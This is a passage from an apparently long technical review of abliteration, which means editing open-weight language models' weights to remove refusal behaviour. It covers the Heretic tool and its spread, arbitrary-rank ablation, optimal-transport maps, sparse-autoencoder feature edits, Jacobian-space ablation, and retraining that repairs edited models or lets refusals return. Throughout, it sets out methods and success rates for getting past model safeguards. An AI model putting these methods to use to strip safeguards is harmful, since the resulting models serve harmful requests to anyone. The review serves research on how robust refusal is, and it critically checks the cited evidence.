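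Using a better judge inside the search helps only to a limited extent. Evseev and colleagues found that an edit optimised against one judge can fail completely with another. Testing the edit on separate prompts, with a judge that the search never used, gives better protection because the edit was not optimised for either.

### What automation changed

Before tools like Heretic, people had to find good settings by trial and error, which took some understanding of transformers and a lot of patience. According to p-e-w, Heretic requires neither, and anyone who can run a command-line program can use it. Its documentation says that processing an 8-billion-parameter Llama model takes about 45 minutes on a consumer graphics card.

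The Financial Times used Heretic to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under 10 minutes without specialist hardware, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), its report as republished by The Irish Times. The edited model then answered questions that the original had refused. Kawin Ethayarajh, who studies AI at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that removing safeguards once took a more informed and persistent person, but "nowadays it's much easier for the average person".

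The newspaper's test shows that a non-specialist can get a model to stop refusing some prompts, but not that the edit was thorough or that the model kept its abilities. Checking those things still takes skill. Weidmann also told the Financial Times that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, but Young's selected MPOA edit of Gemma-4-31B left much of the refusal in place. The two claims don't necessarily conflict, since Weidmann may have used a different model size, a different method or a lower standard for success.

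Much of the expertise has moved from the users to the people who maintain the tool. Before version 2.0, for example, Heretic's documentation listed hybrid models, which combine standard attention with other designs, as not yet supported. Young later used version 2.0 on Qwen3.8-27B, which mixes two kinds of attention. Once someone had understood the new architecture well enough to add support for it, other users could edit the model without that knowledge.

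By the available counts, adoption has grown quickly. Before version 2.0, Heretic's documentation mentioned well over 1,000 community models. By May 2026, Weidmann put the number at more than 3,500 and said that people had downloaded them 13 million times. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the platform hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic in July 2026, including models made by other methods. The download count comes from Heretic's own developer, and it is a poor measure of the number of users because one person can download a model many times.

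Even so, 13 million downloads of 3,500 models is an average of about 3,700 each. Most people who use an edited model have probably never run Heretic and rely instead on a much smaller group who edit new models and publish the results. A faster tool lets that group keep up with each new release. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that this is different from making the edited models available to everyone.

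Google told the Financial Times that abliteration is a known technical challenge for all open models, and that it evaluates its own models before release. GitHub, which hosts Heretic's code, bans material that directly supports unlawful attacks but allows source code that someone could use to develop malware, because of its educational and security value. In October 2026, Hugging Face removed one edited model that its creator had marketed for cyberattacks. It left others with similar descriptions online and didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference.

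## Edits fitted to outputs, with no refusal direction

Every directional edit depends on an assumption about where refusal lies in the residual stream, and a search can only tune the edit within that assumption. Arbitrary-rank ablation (ARA), which Weidmann proposed for Heretic in 2026, does not make this assumption and works directly on each matrix's outputs.

### Three aims in one objective

ARA edits the same two matrices in each layer as directional ablation. For a matrix W, write Y_g for its original outputs on harmless prompts and Y_b for those on harmful prompts, with a tilde for the outputs after the edit. As Young sets it out, ARA looks for the change to W that minimises

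L = w_p ‖Ỹ_g − Y_g‖² + w_s [d(Ỹ_b, Y_g) − w_o d(Ỹ_b, Y_b)].

Here d is the average distance from the outputs in one set to their k nearest neighbours in the other, and the weights w set how much each term counts. The first term penalises any change to harmless outputs. The second falls as harmful outputs approach harmless ones. The third has a minus sign, so it rewards overcorrection, which means moving harmful outputs away from where they started.

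Suppose each output is a single number, with harmless outputs at 0 and 2, one harmful output at 5, and k = 1. Without overcorrection, moving the harmful output to 0 or to 2 would be equally good, because either matches a harmless output. With w_o = 0.5, the bracket equals −1.5 at 2 and −2.5 at 0, so the edit should move the output to 0, which is further from the original refusal. If w_o is above 1, the bracket keeps falling as the output moves below 0, and the best edit would send it far from anything the model normally produces. ARA limits how large the outputs can get by rescaling each row of the edited matrix to its original length before computing them.

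Heretic doesn't apply that rescaling to the finished model, though. The objective gives the same score however long an edited row is, so it doesn't keep the finished model's rows near their original lengths. Only Heretic's search can guard against large changes in length, because it tests the model with the edit as it will be saved.

Heretic fits one matrix at a time with L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that uses recent gradients to estimate how the objective curves. Unlike RDO, this needs no gradients through the whole network. Young describes the objective as close to convex, meaning that it has roughly one valley, but the example has two valleys. The bracket rises to −1 between 2 and 0, so an optimiser that starts at 5 could stop at 2 and miss the better solution.

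The outer search then chooses the range of layers, the three weights and k. In Young's experiments on the larger models, a 100-trial search took a median of 81 minutes with ARA and 18 minutes with a directional method on the same type of graphics card.

### What a fitted edit can reach

Directional ablation removes a direction from a matrix's output whatever the input. ARA can also use differences between the inputs. Take a matrix with two inputs and one output, where the output lies along the refusal direction and the weights are (2, 3). A harmless prompt with input (1, 0) produces 2, and a harmful prompt with input (1, 1) produces 5. Full ablation sets both weights to zero, so the harmless prompt loses its output too. Partial ablation shrinks both outputs in the same proportion. Leaving row lengths aside, a fitted edit can remove only the weight on the second input, which only the harmful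 prompt uses. The weights become (2, 0), and both prompts produce 2.

ARA also doesn't require knowing how many directions refusal occupies. In the earlier example of hacking and fraud prompts, removing the mean difference left the second coordinate in place. ARA measures the distance for each prompt separately, so it still penalizes those remaining differences even though they average to zero. The same would be true if the harmful outputs lay along a curve or in several unconnected clusters, as long as a change to the matrix of rank 50 (the default) can move them.

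This approach is limited because the edited matrix is still linear, and no edit can separate a harmful prompt from a harmless one if both give the matrix the same input. Heretic also fits each matrix separately, so the fit doesn't account for how edits to earlier layers will change the inputs to later matrices.

### The risk of fitting the prompts

A difference-in-means averages over hundreds of prompts, so the peculiarities of any one prompt mostly cancel. ARA has much more freedom to fit them, because a rank-50 change to a large matrix can have hundreds of thousands of adjustable numbers. Young fitted each edit to 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts. The nearest-neighbour distance makes the fit more dependent on those prompts, because it draws each harmful output towards the few harmless outputs closest to it, and a different sample of harmless prompts would supply different targets.

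Young raises overfitting as a possibility but doesn't measure it directly. Some evidence suggests that the prompts don't fully determine the fit. Heretic has to refit the ARA edit when it exports the chosen model. When Young did this on a different graphics card from the one used in the search, the number of refusals on the 100 search prompts changed by five to nine, compared with at most two on the same machine. Small numerical differences between machines shouldn't matter this much if the objective has one clear solution.

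### Weidmann's claim about recent models

Weidmann argued for ARA on the grounds that directional edits are becoming less effective on newer models. He wrote that older models "can usually be decensored quite easily with standard abliteration", and that ARA's advantage appears on the latest generation. This departs from the tool's earlier documentation, by p-e-w, which presents the tool as an advanced form of directional ablation.

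His evidence was thin. In a pull request (a proposed change to Heretic's code) that nobody had reviewed as research, he reported that ARA reached fewer refusals at a lower KL divergence than any directional result on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The project never merged that request, and ARA entered version 2.0 through a later one. A result on one recent model can't establish a trend across generations, which would require comparing older and newer models under the same conditions.

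Counts like these may also be too low. Another pull request, for removing several self-organising-map directions, reported three refusals out of 100 on gpt-oss-20b. In its comparison of scoring methods, phrase matching found three to five refusals per 100 prompts, while a language-model judge found more than 33. Results on model cards have also been hard to reproduce. The Hugging Face account heretic-org reported no refusals out of 100 for an ARA edit of Qwen3.8-27B, but Young's two runs with the same defaults left 59 and 63 refusals. Young's rule capped the KL divergence, which may explain some of the gap.

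Before Young's study, ARA had no published evaluation, and Young's independent comparison supports Weidmann's claim for some model families but not others.

### Matching a whole distribution

In *Efficient Refusal Ablation in LLM through Optimal Transport*, Nanfack, Belilovsky and Dohmatob (2026) have a similar aim but work on the residual stream. They look for a map that turns the distribution of activations from harmful prompts into the distribution from harmless ones while moving the activations as little as possible.

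In one dimension, suppose harmful prompts have the values 4, 6 and 8 and harmless prompts have 1, 2 and 3. The harmful values have a mean of 6 and are twice as spread out as the harmless ones, whose mean is 2. The transport map therefore halves each value's distance from 6 and centres the result on 2:

T(x) = 2 + ½(x − 6).

This sends 4, 6 and 8 to 1, 2 and 3. Sending them to 3, 2 and 1 would match the harmless values equally well, but the squared distances would total 66 instead of 50.

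| Edit | Harmful values (4, 6, 8) become | Harmless values (1, 2, 3) become |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the coordinate | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Affine edit | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Subtracting the difference in means | 0, 2, 4 | −3, −2, −1 |
| Transport | 1, 2, 3 | −0.5, 0, 0.5 |

Deleting a direction gives every harmful prompt the same value along it, a value that no harmless prompt had. Transport keeps the differences between harmful prompts and rescales them to match the spread among harmless prompts.

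The last column shows a weakness that the paper doesn't discuss. The procedure doesn't check whether a prompt is harmful, so the map also moves harmless prompts from their original positions. ARA's first term is meant to prevent this, but transport has no equivalent term.

In many dimensions, the map between two bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions is T(x) = μ₂ + A(x − μ₁), where μ₁ and μ₂ are the harmful and harmless means and the matrix A converts the spread of the harmful activations into that of the harmless ones. If the two spreads are equal, A is the identity and the map just subtracts the difference in means. 128 prompts are too few to estimate A across thousands of dimensions, so Nanfack and colleagues compute it only along the principal components, the few directions in which the activations vary most. As printed, their formula would erase everything outside those directions. This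 is probably a mistake, because they state that the rest of the activation stays unchanged, and the models could hardly have written fluent text if it were erased.

The map acts on activations while the model runs, so it isn't yet abliteration, which edits the weights. It would be hard to build into the weights because the residual stream at the chosen layer contains the output of every earlier layer, and because the map also adds a constant. Young found no public code for it.

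### What transport achieved

Nanfack and colleagues tested six models on HarmBench, with Llama Guard 2 as the judge. They compared transport at one or two layers near the middle of the network with two baselines, directional ablation at every layer and activation transport. Rodriguez and colleagues introduced activation transport in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) for purposes such as making text less toxic. It fits a separate one-dimensional map to each coordinate and so ignores how the coordinates vary together. The table gives attack success rates.

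| Model | Directional ablation | Activation transport | Optimal transport, one layer | Optimal transport, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 70.7% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 80.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 46.5% | 78.5% | 79.3% | 83.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.7% | 74.3% | 74.7% | 83.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.9% | 75.1% | 79.4% | 81.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 79.5% | 60.0% | 84.4% | 83.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 57.6% | 35.2% | 45.8% | 75.9% |

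The two-layer version beat the better baseline by 4 to 18 percentage points. The row for Qwen2.5 14B is doubtful because the paper's text gives 69.8% for the one-layer result, which would put it below directional ablation. The row's two-layer figure is also identical to Llama 2 13B's, including the margin of error.

The directional baseline may be weak too. Arditi and colleagues reported 79.9% for Llama 2 7B without a system prompt, about the same as two-layer transport, though the two papers may have judged answers differently. Arditi and colleagues chose their direction from several token positions, while Nanfack and colleagues used only the last one.

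One-layer transport's advantage over directional ablation doesn't seem to come from the choice of layer. On Llama 2 13B, Nanfack and colleagues ran one-layer transport at the layer that had supplied the best refusal direction, and it scored 75.5%, compared with 46.5% for directional ablation. It led activation transport by only about four points at the same layer, and by about one point at activation transport's best layer.

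The higher success rates sometimes came with more damage. Directional ablation barely changed perplexity on any model. Two-layer transport raised Llama 2 7B's perplexity on general text from 9.2 to 15.9, and Qwen2.5 7B's perplexity on ordinary instructions from 6.1 to 24.7, with large differences between runs. It did little harm to Llama 2 13B's perplexity, but even the one-layer version reduced that model's accuracy on school maths problems from 28.0% to 21.4%. The paper counts this loss of almost a quarter of the correct answers as comparable performance.

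A high attack success rate can also be misleading here. When Nanfack and colleagues applied the map close to the output of Llama 2 13B, the success rate was 81.8%, almost as high as at the best layer, but the answers were just the word "Sure" repeated.

### Why these results don't count dimensions

Nanfack and colleagues' own tests give little support to their claim that the gains come from structure in many dimensions that a single direction misses. On Llama 2 13B, the success rate was 81.1% with one principal component and 82.4% with two. On Qwen2.5 14B, it was 73.6% with one and 73.0% with two. With one component, the map can only rescale activations along a single axis and add a constant, so its advantage over directional ablation must come from something else, such as the choice of axis or the level to which it moves the activations. Using ten components lowered the success rate on both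 models and made their text far worse, but this could be estimation noise from having so few prompts, so it isn't evidence that refusal is one-dimensional.

ARA's rank of 50 is also a poor guide to how many dimensions refusal has. In the example with weights (2, 3), the matrix has only one output, so refusal there must be one-dimensional. The fitted edit still does better than deleting the output, because it uses the inputs to distinguish the prompts.

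Young's comparison of ARA with directional edits of rank one to six can't settle the question either, because the methods also differ in objective and search. Fitting ARA at both rank one and rank 50, with the same objective and search, would at least isolate the effect of rank, but Young ran it only at rank 50.

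## The view that smaller features are better targets than directions

ARA targets a module's whole output rather than the refusal direction. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders try to split the direction into smaller parts, so that they can remove the parts that cause refusal and leave the rest.

### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite an activation x as

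x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + ε,

where dᵢ is the fixed direction of feature i, fᵢ is how active that feature is (never below zero), b is a constant and ε is the error left over. Most of the f's are zero for any given activation. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), which studies Qwen3-1.7B, the autoencoder rewrites a vector of 2,048 numbers using 50 of 32,768 possible features. Nobody tells the network what the features should mean. Researchers work that out from the text that activates a feature and from what happens when they change it.

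Suppose a stream has two dimensions and the autoencoder has learned three features, with directions (1, 0) for danger, (0, 1) for declining, and (−0.6, 0.8) for poetry. A harmful request about poison might have danger at 3 and declining at 2, which gives (3, 2) if we leave out b and ε. If harmful prompts average (3, 2) and harmless prompts average (0, 0), the difference-in-means is also (3, 2), so the refusal direction is a sum of two features, only one of which concerns refusing.

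| Prompt | Activation | Refusal direction ablated | "Declining" feature switched off | Direction (0, 1) ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request about poison | (3, 2) | (0, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| History question about poison | (3, 0) | (0.9, −1.4) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Request for a poem | (−3, 4) | (−2.8, 4.2) | (−3, 4) | (−3, 0) |

The fourth column shows the best argument for working with features. Switching off "declining" makes the harmful request resemble the history question. Later layers still receive the information that the subject is dangerous, which may be needed for a good answer, but they receive no signal to decline. The other two prompts don't change because the feature was already off, whereas directional ablation changes all three.

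### Are the features really separate?

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, looked for separate parts of refusal in Gemma 2 9B by comparing refusals of harmful requests with refusals to discuss the model's own instructions. Switching off 250 features linked to harmful requests cut refusal of those requests from 100% to 55% and left refusal to discuss instructions at 100%. Switching off 250 features linked to questions about the model cut refusal to discuss instructions to 35% and left refusal of harmful requests at 95%.

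This supports the idea that refusal has separable parts, although each test used only 10 to 20 prompts. The second result is also weaker than its 45-point drop suggests. According to a judge model's assessment, the edit mostly turned formal refusals into vaguer deflections, so the model disclosed little more than before. The edit also switched off 250 features, whereas removing a single direction often suppresses nearly all refusals.

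Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for a much smaller set of features in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In each layer, they kept the ten features whose directions were most similar to the refusal direction. They then used attribution patching, a gradient-based method, to estimate how much each of these features affected the model's preference for opening with "I", as in "I cannot help", over the word it would open with after directional ablation. They kept the 20 features with the largest effects and multiplied their activations by a negative number, which reverses the features instead of switching them off.

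The method needed both steps. Similarity alone found effective features in Llama but not in Gemma. Attribution alone did badly, and in Gemma it often picked features for things like creativity or programming syntax. Because every candidate has to resemble the refusal direction, the method can't find a refusal mechanism that the direction doesn't capture at all. Yeo and colleagues treat directional ablation as an upper bound on how well feature edits can work. They also chose features separately for each test prompt, so their results don't show how well one fixed set would work on new prompts.

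They found features for seven categories of harmful request, and labelled those that appeared in every category "refusal" and the others "harm". Reversing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, while reversing random features reduced it by 5% and 19%. In Llama, reversing the harm features while holding the refusal features at their original values did little to stop refusal. Both results are consistent with the features that detect harm activating the features that produce refusal.

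The labels may be wrong, though, because a feature for danger in general would also appear in all seven categories and be counted as a refusal feature.

The effects on capability depended on the model. ARC is a set of science questions.

| Accuracy | Unedited | Directional ablation | Features reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 62.2% | 59.8% | 60.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, ARC | 73.7% | 69.4% | 72.9% |
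| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 83.7% | 84.4% | 84.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC | 81.7% | 81.1% | 77.6% |

The feature edit did less damage than ablation on Gemma, as supporters of feature edits would expect, but more on Llama. The average loss per token on answers to ordinary instructions, where lower is better, followed the same pattern. In Gemma it rose from 0.291 to 0.310 with the feature edit and to 0.337 with ablation, while in Llama it rose from 0.145 to 0.224 with the feature edit and to 0.150 with ablation.

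### What amplifying a refusal feature costs

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, amplified refusal features to make Phi-3 Mini safer, which is the opposite of abliteration. They collected 52 features that were active while the model refused a single harmful request, amplified each in turn on 250 test prompts, and chose the one that increased refusals most. The main experiments held this feature at a fixed high value on every prompt.

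| | Unedited | Amplified | Amplified more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The model never refused a benchmark question, so refusals don't explain the lower scores. Error in the autoencoder doesn't explain them either, because passing activations through it without changing any feature left MMLU at 66.5% and raised GSM8K to 85.7%. The same trade-off appeared in Llama 3.1 8B, where an edit that raised refusal of harmful prompts from 59.8% to 80.0% lowered GSM8K from 78.9% to 60.7%.

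Amplifying a refusal feature probably damages general ability because it forces the feature to be active where it normally wouldn't be. In a control experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, amplifying a feature for Western philosophy could do even more damage. This explanation is simpler than the one they suggest, which is that refusal features may be more entangled with general ability than people had assumed. Removing a feature doesn't have this problem, because the feature is usually off on harmless prompts. These results are therefore weak evidence of how much a feature-based form of abliteration would damage general ability.

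### Feature edits against directional ablation

*CRaFT* (Kim, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares several feature edits with directional ablation on Gemma 3 1B. Its own method uses a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The transcoder takes the residual stream before each MLP as input and predicts the outputs of the MLPs in that layer and later ones, so researchers can trace how one feature affects later features and the model's output.

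They chose 100 harmful prompts for which the model was about equally likely to start its reply with "I" (a refusal) or "Okay" (an answer). For each prompt, they added up each feature's effects along every path to those two words. They then reversed the feature with the greatest average influence.

For the table, Llama Guard 4 labels answers as unsafe, and a second model scores them from 0 to 5 for how specific and convincing they are, with refusals scoring 0. Both figures are averages over four benchmarks. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

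| Edit | Unsafe answers | Score | Change in MMLU | Change in IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 0.53 | – | – |
| Directional ablation | 33.9% | 0.60 | −41.0 points | −30.0 points |
| Features chosen by Yeo and colleagues' method | 41.4% | 1.37 | 0.0 | −8.0 points |
| Feature chosen by O'Brien and colleagues' method | 8.0% | 0.68 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CRaFT | 57.4% | 2.90 | +0.1 points | −0.5 points |

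This comparison shows only that a feature edit can beat a failed directional ablation. The directional edit had broken the model, which didn't give a readable answer to any of the 1,531 MMLU questions. Kim and colleagues had loosened the usual limit on changes to harmless behaviour and dropped the requirement that adding the direction causes refusal, because the original thresholds were too strict for this small model. Lai also found that outliers can ruin the refusal direction in the Gemma 3 family, and the comparison includes no edit with clipping or projection.

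On JailbreakBench, editing features chosen for strong activation left the rate of unsafe answers at 3% to 5%, no higher than in the unedited model, while editing the feature chosen for its influence raised it to 62%. A feature can therefore respond strongly to harmful prompts without doing much to cause refusal. The poor result for O'Brien and colleagues' method suggests that a feature that can produce refusals when amplified may not be necessary for them.

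The most influential feature came from one of the model's earliest layers. It seems more likely to represent something about the request than the act of refusing, which doesn't fit the plan of leaving detection alone and removing only the refusal.

Reversing more features made the results worse. The unsafe rate fell to 32% with the two most influential features reversed and to 10% with three, while the number of repetitive answers out of 100 rose from 22 to 86.

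### Obstacles to using features

Some of the refusal signal may lie in the error term ε, which no feature describes. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports that about 16% of the refusal direction's variance in Llama 3.3 70B fell in this term. Better training can reduce this error. Yeo and colleagues found that an autoencoder trained on Gemma's base model rebuilt the refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.86, which rose to 0.98 after further training on chats.

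An editor also has to decide what to do with the error. Passing on only the rebuilt activation discards it, along with anything useful it contained. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) avoids this by subtracting only the chosen features from the original activation:

x′ = x − Σ fᵢdᵢ.

This preserves the rest of the activation, but it also preserves any refusal signal hidden in the error.

Features are also less clearly defined than "danger" and "declining" in the example. One autoencoder might have a single feature for declining, while a larger one might have separate features for declining drug questions and declining hacking questions. Someone editing the model who found only one of these would leave the other in place. However, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* finds a core of features that different types of refusal share, alongside features for particular styles.

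The effect of removing a feature can also depend on the random seed used to train the autoencoder. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained pairs of autoencoders on image models, with a different seed for each autoencoder, and matched their features. Removing a feature and removing its match had nearly the same effect for only 12% to 70% of matched features, depending on the setting. Refusal features in language models may be more stable, but someone editing a model can't assume they are.

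Each model also needs its own autoencoder. O'Brien and colleagues spent around a week training theirs on one data-centre graphics card, while a difference-in-means direction needs only a few hundred prompts. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides autoencoders for several Qwen3 models, but an editor still has to find the refusal feature in each one. Kim and colleagues could extend their tests to only two more models, both small, because few models had suitable transcoders.

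The biggest obstacle for abliteration is making the edit permanent. All these experiments change features while the model runs, and a weight matrix can't generally reproduce those changes. In the example, the poem's activation equals twice the harmful request's minus three times the history question's. Switching off "declining" sends the request's and the question's activations to (3, 0). Any matrix that does this must send the poem's activation to 2 × (3, 0) − 3 × (3, 0) = (−3, 0), but the feature edit leaves it at (−3, 4).

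An editor could build the autoencoder into the model, but this would change the model's architecture and slow it down. The alternative is removing the feature's direction from the weights, as in the last column of the first table. This is ordinary abliteration with a direction from a different source, and it damages the poem because the poetry feature overlaps with the direction for declining.

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* tested this kind of linear removal on Llama 3.3 70B by ablating the directions of its top refusal features. The model refused about 78% of harmful prompts before the edit. It still refused 76% with one direction removed, 50% with five, 32% with ten and 12% with twenty. Individual features may be too small a target for this edit, and removing twenty directions loses much of the precision that made features attractive.

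### Jacobian-space ablation

Jacobian-space ablation also tries to remove only the part of the signal that matters, but it does so with a direction, which an editor can remove from the weights. It uses the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change to the stream at one layer affects a later layer. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) defines the lens as an average of derivatives over many passages of text:

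J = E[∂h_later / ∂h_early].

Multiplying an early-layer vector by J gives its average effect at the later layer, and multiplying a later-layer vector by Jᵀ gives the early direction that affects it most. According to Young, the method computes a refusal direction in the space the lens defines and then maps it back to the residual stream.

Suppose the difference-in-means is (3, 4), and later layers respond fully to the second coordinate but only a tenth as strongly to the first. J then turns (3, 4) into (0.3, 4), and Jᵀ turns that into (0.03, 4). Ablating this direction removes almost nothing from the first coordinate, so any harmless information in that coordinate remains.

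Young reports that the method removed little refusal in its developers' tests. The part of the difference that the lens discards may therefore also matter for refusal.

Averaging could be responsible, because if a coordinate pushes towards refusal in some contexts and away from it in others, the effects cancel and the coordinate looks unimportant in the lens. Another possible reason is that derivatives describe small changes, while ablation can make a large one. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) points out that a lens direction that works well for reading a model's state may not work well for changing it.

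Still, it is reasonable to look at how later computation uses a direction. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compared several directions for a different kind of refusal, in which the model says a question falls after its knowledge cutoff. The direction of one feature linked to the opening words of these refusals needed only about half as large a push to produce them as a classifier's direction did. But even when a hard push along either direction made every answer begin like a refusal, only about a third of the answers were actually refusals.

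The original code for Jacobian-space ablation changes the activations of one particular model as it runs. Young converted the method into a weight edit but could apply it only to the two small Qwen models, because the others had no lens.

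## Repairing an edited model by further training

All the methods so far try to reduce the damage done by the edit. Some practitioners accept the damage and repair it by training the edited model, which they call healing. This gives up abliteration's advantage of avoiding gradient-based training, so editing first is worthwhile only if it leads to a better model than training alone.

### Labonne's repaired model

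Labonne described the best-known case in *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration* (2024). He applied plain abliteration to a merge of several 8-billion-parameter models. The edited model answered all four of his harmful test prompts, but it scored lower than the original on every benchmark he ran.

Labonne expected fine-tuning on example answers to do more harm, so he used direct preference optimisation. This method trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one labelled as better. It makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. In a repair, the starting model is the edited one, so the penalty doesn't pull the model back towards the original.

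Labonne's model card for the repaired version lists scores on four groups of tests, including AGIEval (exam questions), GPT4All (mostly common sense), and BIG-bench (a mixture of reasoning tasks).

| Test | Original | Edited | Edited, then trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | 44.13 | 43.29 | 43.73 |
| GPT4All | 73.52 | 73.33 | 73.60 |
| TruthfulQA | 59.05 | 57.47 | 59.36 |
| BIG-bench | 46.77 | 46.17 | 46.80 |
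| Average | 55.87 | 55.06 | 55.87 |

The average benchmark score returned to its original value, but the AGIEval score recovered only about half of its loss. More than half of the total recovery came from TruthfulQA. Labonne reports that the training didn't improve the GSM8K score and suggests that the training data needed more maths. The edit had lowered the average by less than a point, and he gives no margins of error, so some of these changes could be noise.

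Another of Labonne's model cards lists a similar case with Llama 3 8B. The original model averaged 51.34 on the same tests, an edited version 51.21, and a version with both an edit and preference training 52.26. Labonne doesn't say whether he trained the edited version listed or a different one.

Most of the gain over the original again came from TruthfulQA, on which the original scored 51.65, the edited version 52.44 and the trained version 54.22. Training raised this score even though the edit hadn't lowered it. Preference training may therefore raise TruthfulQA scores whether or not an edit has damaged the model, which makes the recovery in the first case less convincing.

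Labonne calls the first repaired model "fully uncensored", but he reports no refusal rate for it.

### Three meanings of healing

People use "healing" for three different aims. One is to recover skills that the edit damaged, usually by training on harmless data. Another is to remove refusals that the edit missed, by training the model further towards compliance. The last is to make the model better than the original, whether or not the edit damaged it. A single training run can do all three, so a higher score afterwards doesn't show which of them happened.

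To measure recovery, a researcher has to give the unedited model the same training. Suppose the benchmark scores are:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60 | 63 |
| Edited model | 56 | 60 |

The trained edited model matches the untrained original, which looks like a complete repair. But the same training also raised the original by 3 points, so most of the edited model's gain may be a general benefit of the training. The amount of recovery is

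(60 − 56) − (63 − 60) = 1 point.

The edit lowered the score by 4 points, and after further training the edited model still scores 3 points below an unedited model given the same training. Labonne's published scores don't include this control in either case, so we can't tell from them how much of the loss his training repaired.

To measure whether compliant answers in the training data further reduce refusals, a researcher can train one copy of the edited model on harmless data alone and another on the same data plus compliant answers to harmful requests, then compare their refusal rates on new harmful prompts. Because this kind of training can remove refusals by itself, the researcher could also train the unedited model on those answers to see whether the edit contributed anything.

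If an edited model scores higher than the original after further training, either the edit or the training could have caused the improvement. If the unedited model improves just as much with the same training, the edit didn't cause it. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised an edited 70-billion-parameter Llama model's scores on harmless technical tasks well above the unedited model's, so most of that gain wasn't repair of damage from the edit.

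### Not every lower score is a lost skill

Recent evidence on what damage there is to repair comes mainly from practitioners' reports. In *Gemma 4 12B Unified*, Abliterlitics, an open-source project that analyses published edits, compared 12 modified versions of a Gemma model that reasons at length before it answers. One edited version scored 66.9% on GSM8K, about 15 points below the original's 82.0%, which looks like a serious loss of mathematical ability.

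But the edited model failed to finish its reasoning on 24.0% of the problems, compared with 7.6% for the original. On the problems each model finished, the edited model scored 88.0% and the original 88.7%. Abliterlitics concludes that the drop came entirely from unfinished reasoning. That may be slightly overstated, because the problems the edited model didn't finish were probably harder than average, and excluding them raises its score. Still, most of the damage seems to come from reasoning that doesn't end, which training could fix without teaching the model any maths.

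Formatting can have a similar effect. In *Gemma4 e4b abliterlitics*, a comparison of 23 modified versions of a smaller Gemma model, one version scored 60.4% when the scorer required the expected answer format and 81.0% when it accepted other formats. A little training on almost any well-formatted answers might close much of that gap.

In the same comparison, 15 of the 23 versions scored higher than the original on GSM8K under the strict format, which the report attributes to shorter reasoning. A model can therefore score above the original without learning anything new, which is another reason to be careful when interpreting a repair that ends above the starting score.

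### Refusals can come back

Training an edited model can also undo the edit's intended effect. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested whether the edits to five abliterated chat models survived ordinary later training. Training meant to repair a model carries the same risk.

They fine-tuned one copy of each edited model on general instructions and example answers, and trained another with reinforcement learning. They also fine-tuned the unedited models in the same way as a control. The table gives refusal rates on 100 harmful prompts, as labelled by a judge model.

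| Model | Unedited | Edited | Edited, then fine-tuned | Edited, then reinforcement learning | Unedited, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% | 99% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% | 96% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% | 98% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% | 79% |

Fine-tuning brought back much of the refusal in every model, although Glass and colleagues estimate that only about one in a thousand training examples was a refusal. Reinforcement learning brought back very little. The two kinds of training used different data, so the results don't show that reinforcement learning generally preserves an edit better. Reinforcement learning may have restored less refusal because it trains on the model's own answers, and a model that almost never refuses produces few refusals to reward.

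Fine-tuning brought the edited SOLAR's refusal rate to slightly above the unedited model's 60%, which Glass and colleagues describe as a complete reversal. But in the control, the same fine-tuning raised the unedited SOLAR's rate to 79%, so the edited model's rate was still 17 points lower.

Glass and colleagues think the refusals in the training data caused the recovery. For comparison, they edited the models to give shorter answers, a change that little in the training data would counteract. These edits survived fine-tuning better on average, but Qwen and SOLAR lost most of that effect too, so some models may return to their old behaviour more easily than others. They didn't vary the number of refusals in the data, which would test their explanation directly.

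### Has the edit been undone?

The obvious explanation for returning refusals is that training puts the refusal direction back into the weights. To check this, Glass and colleagues measured how strongly each matrix W writes along the direction r, and calculated

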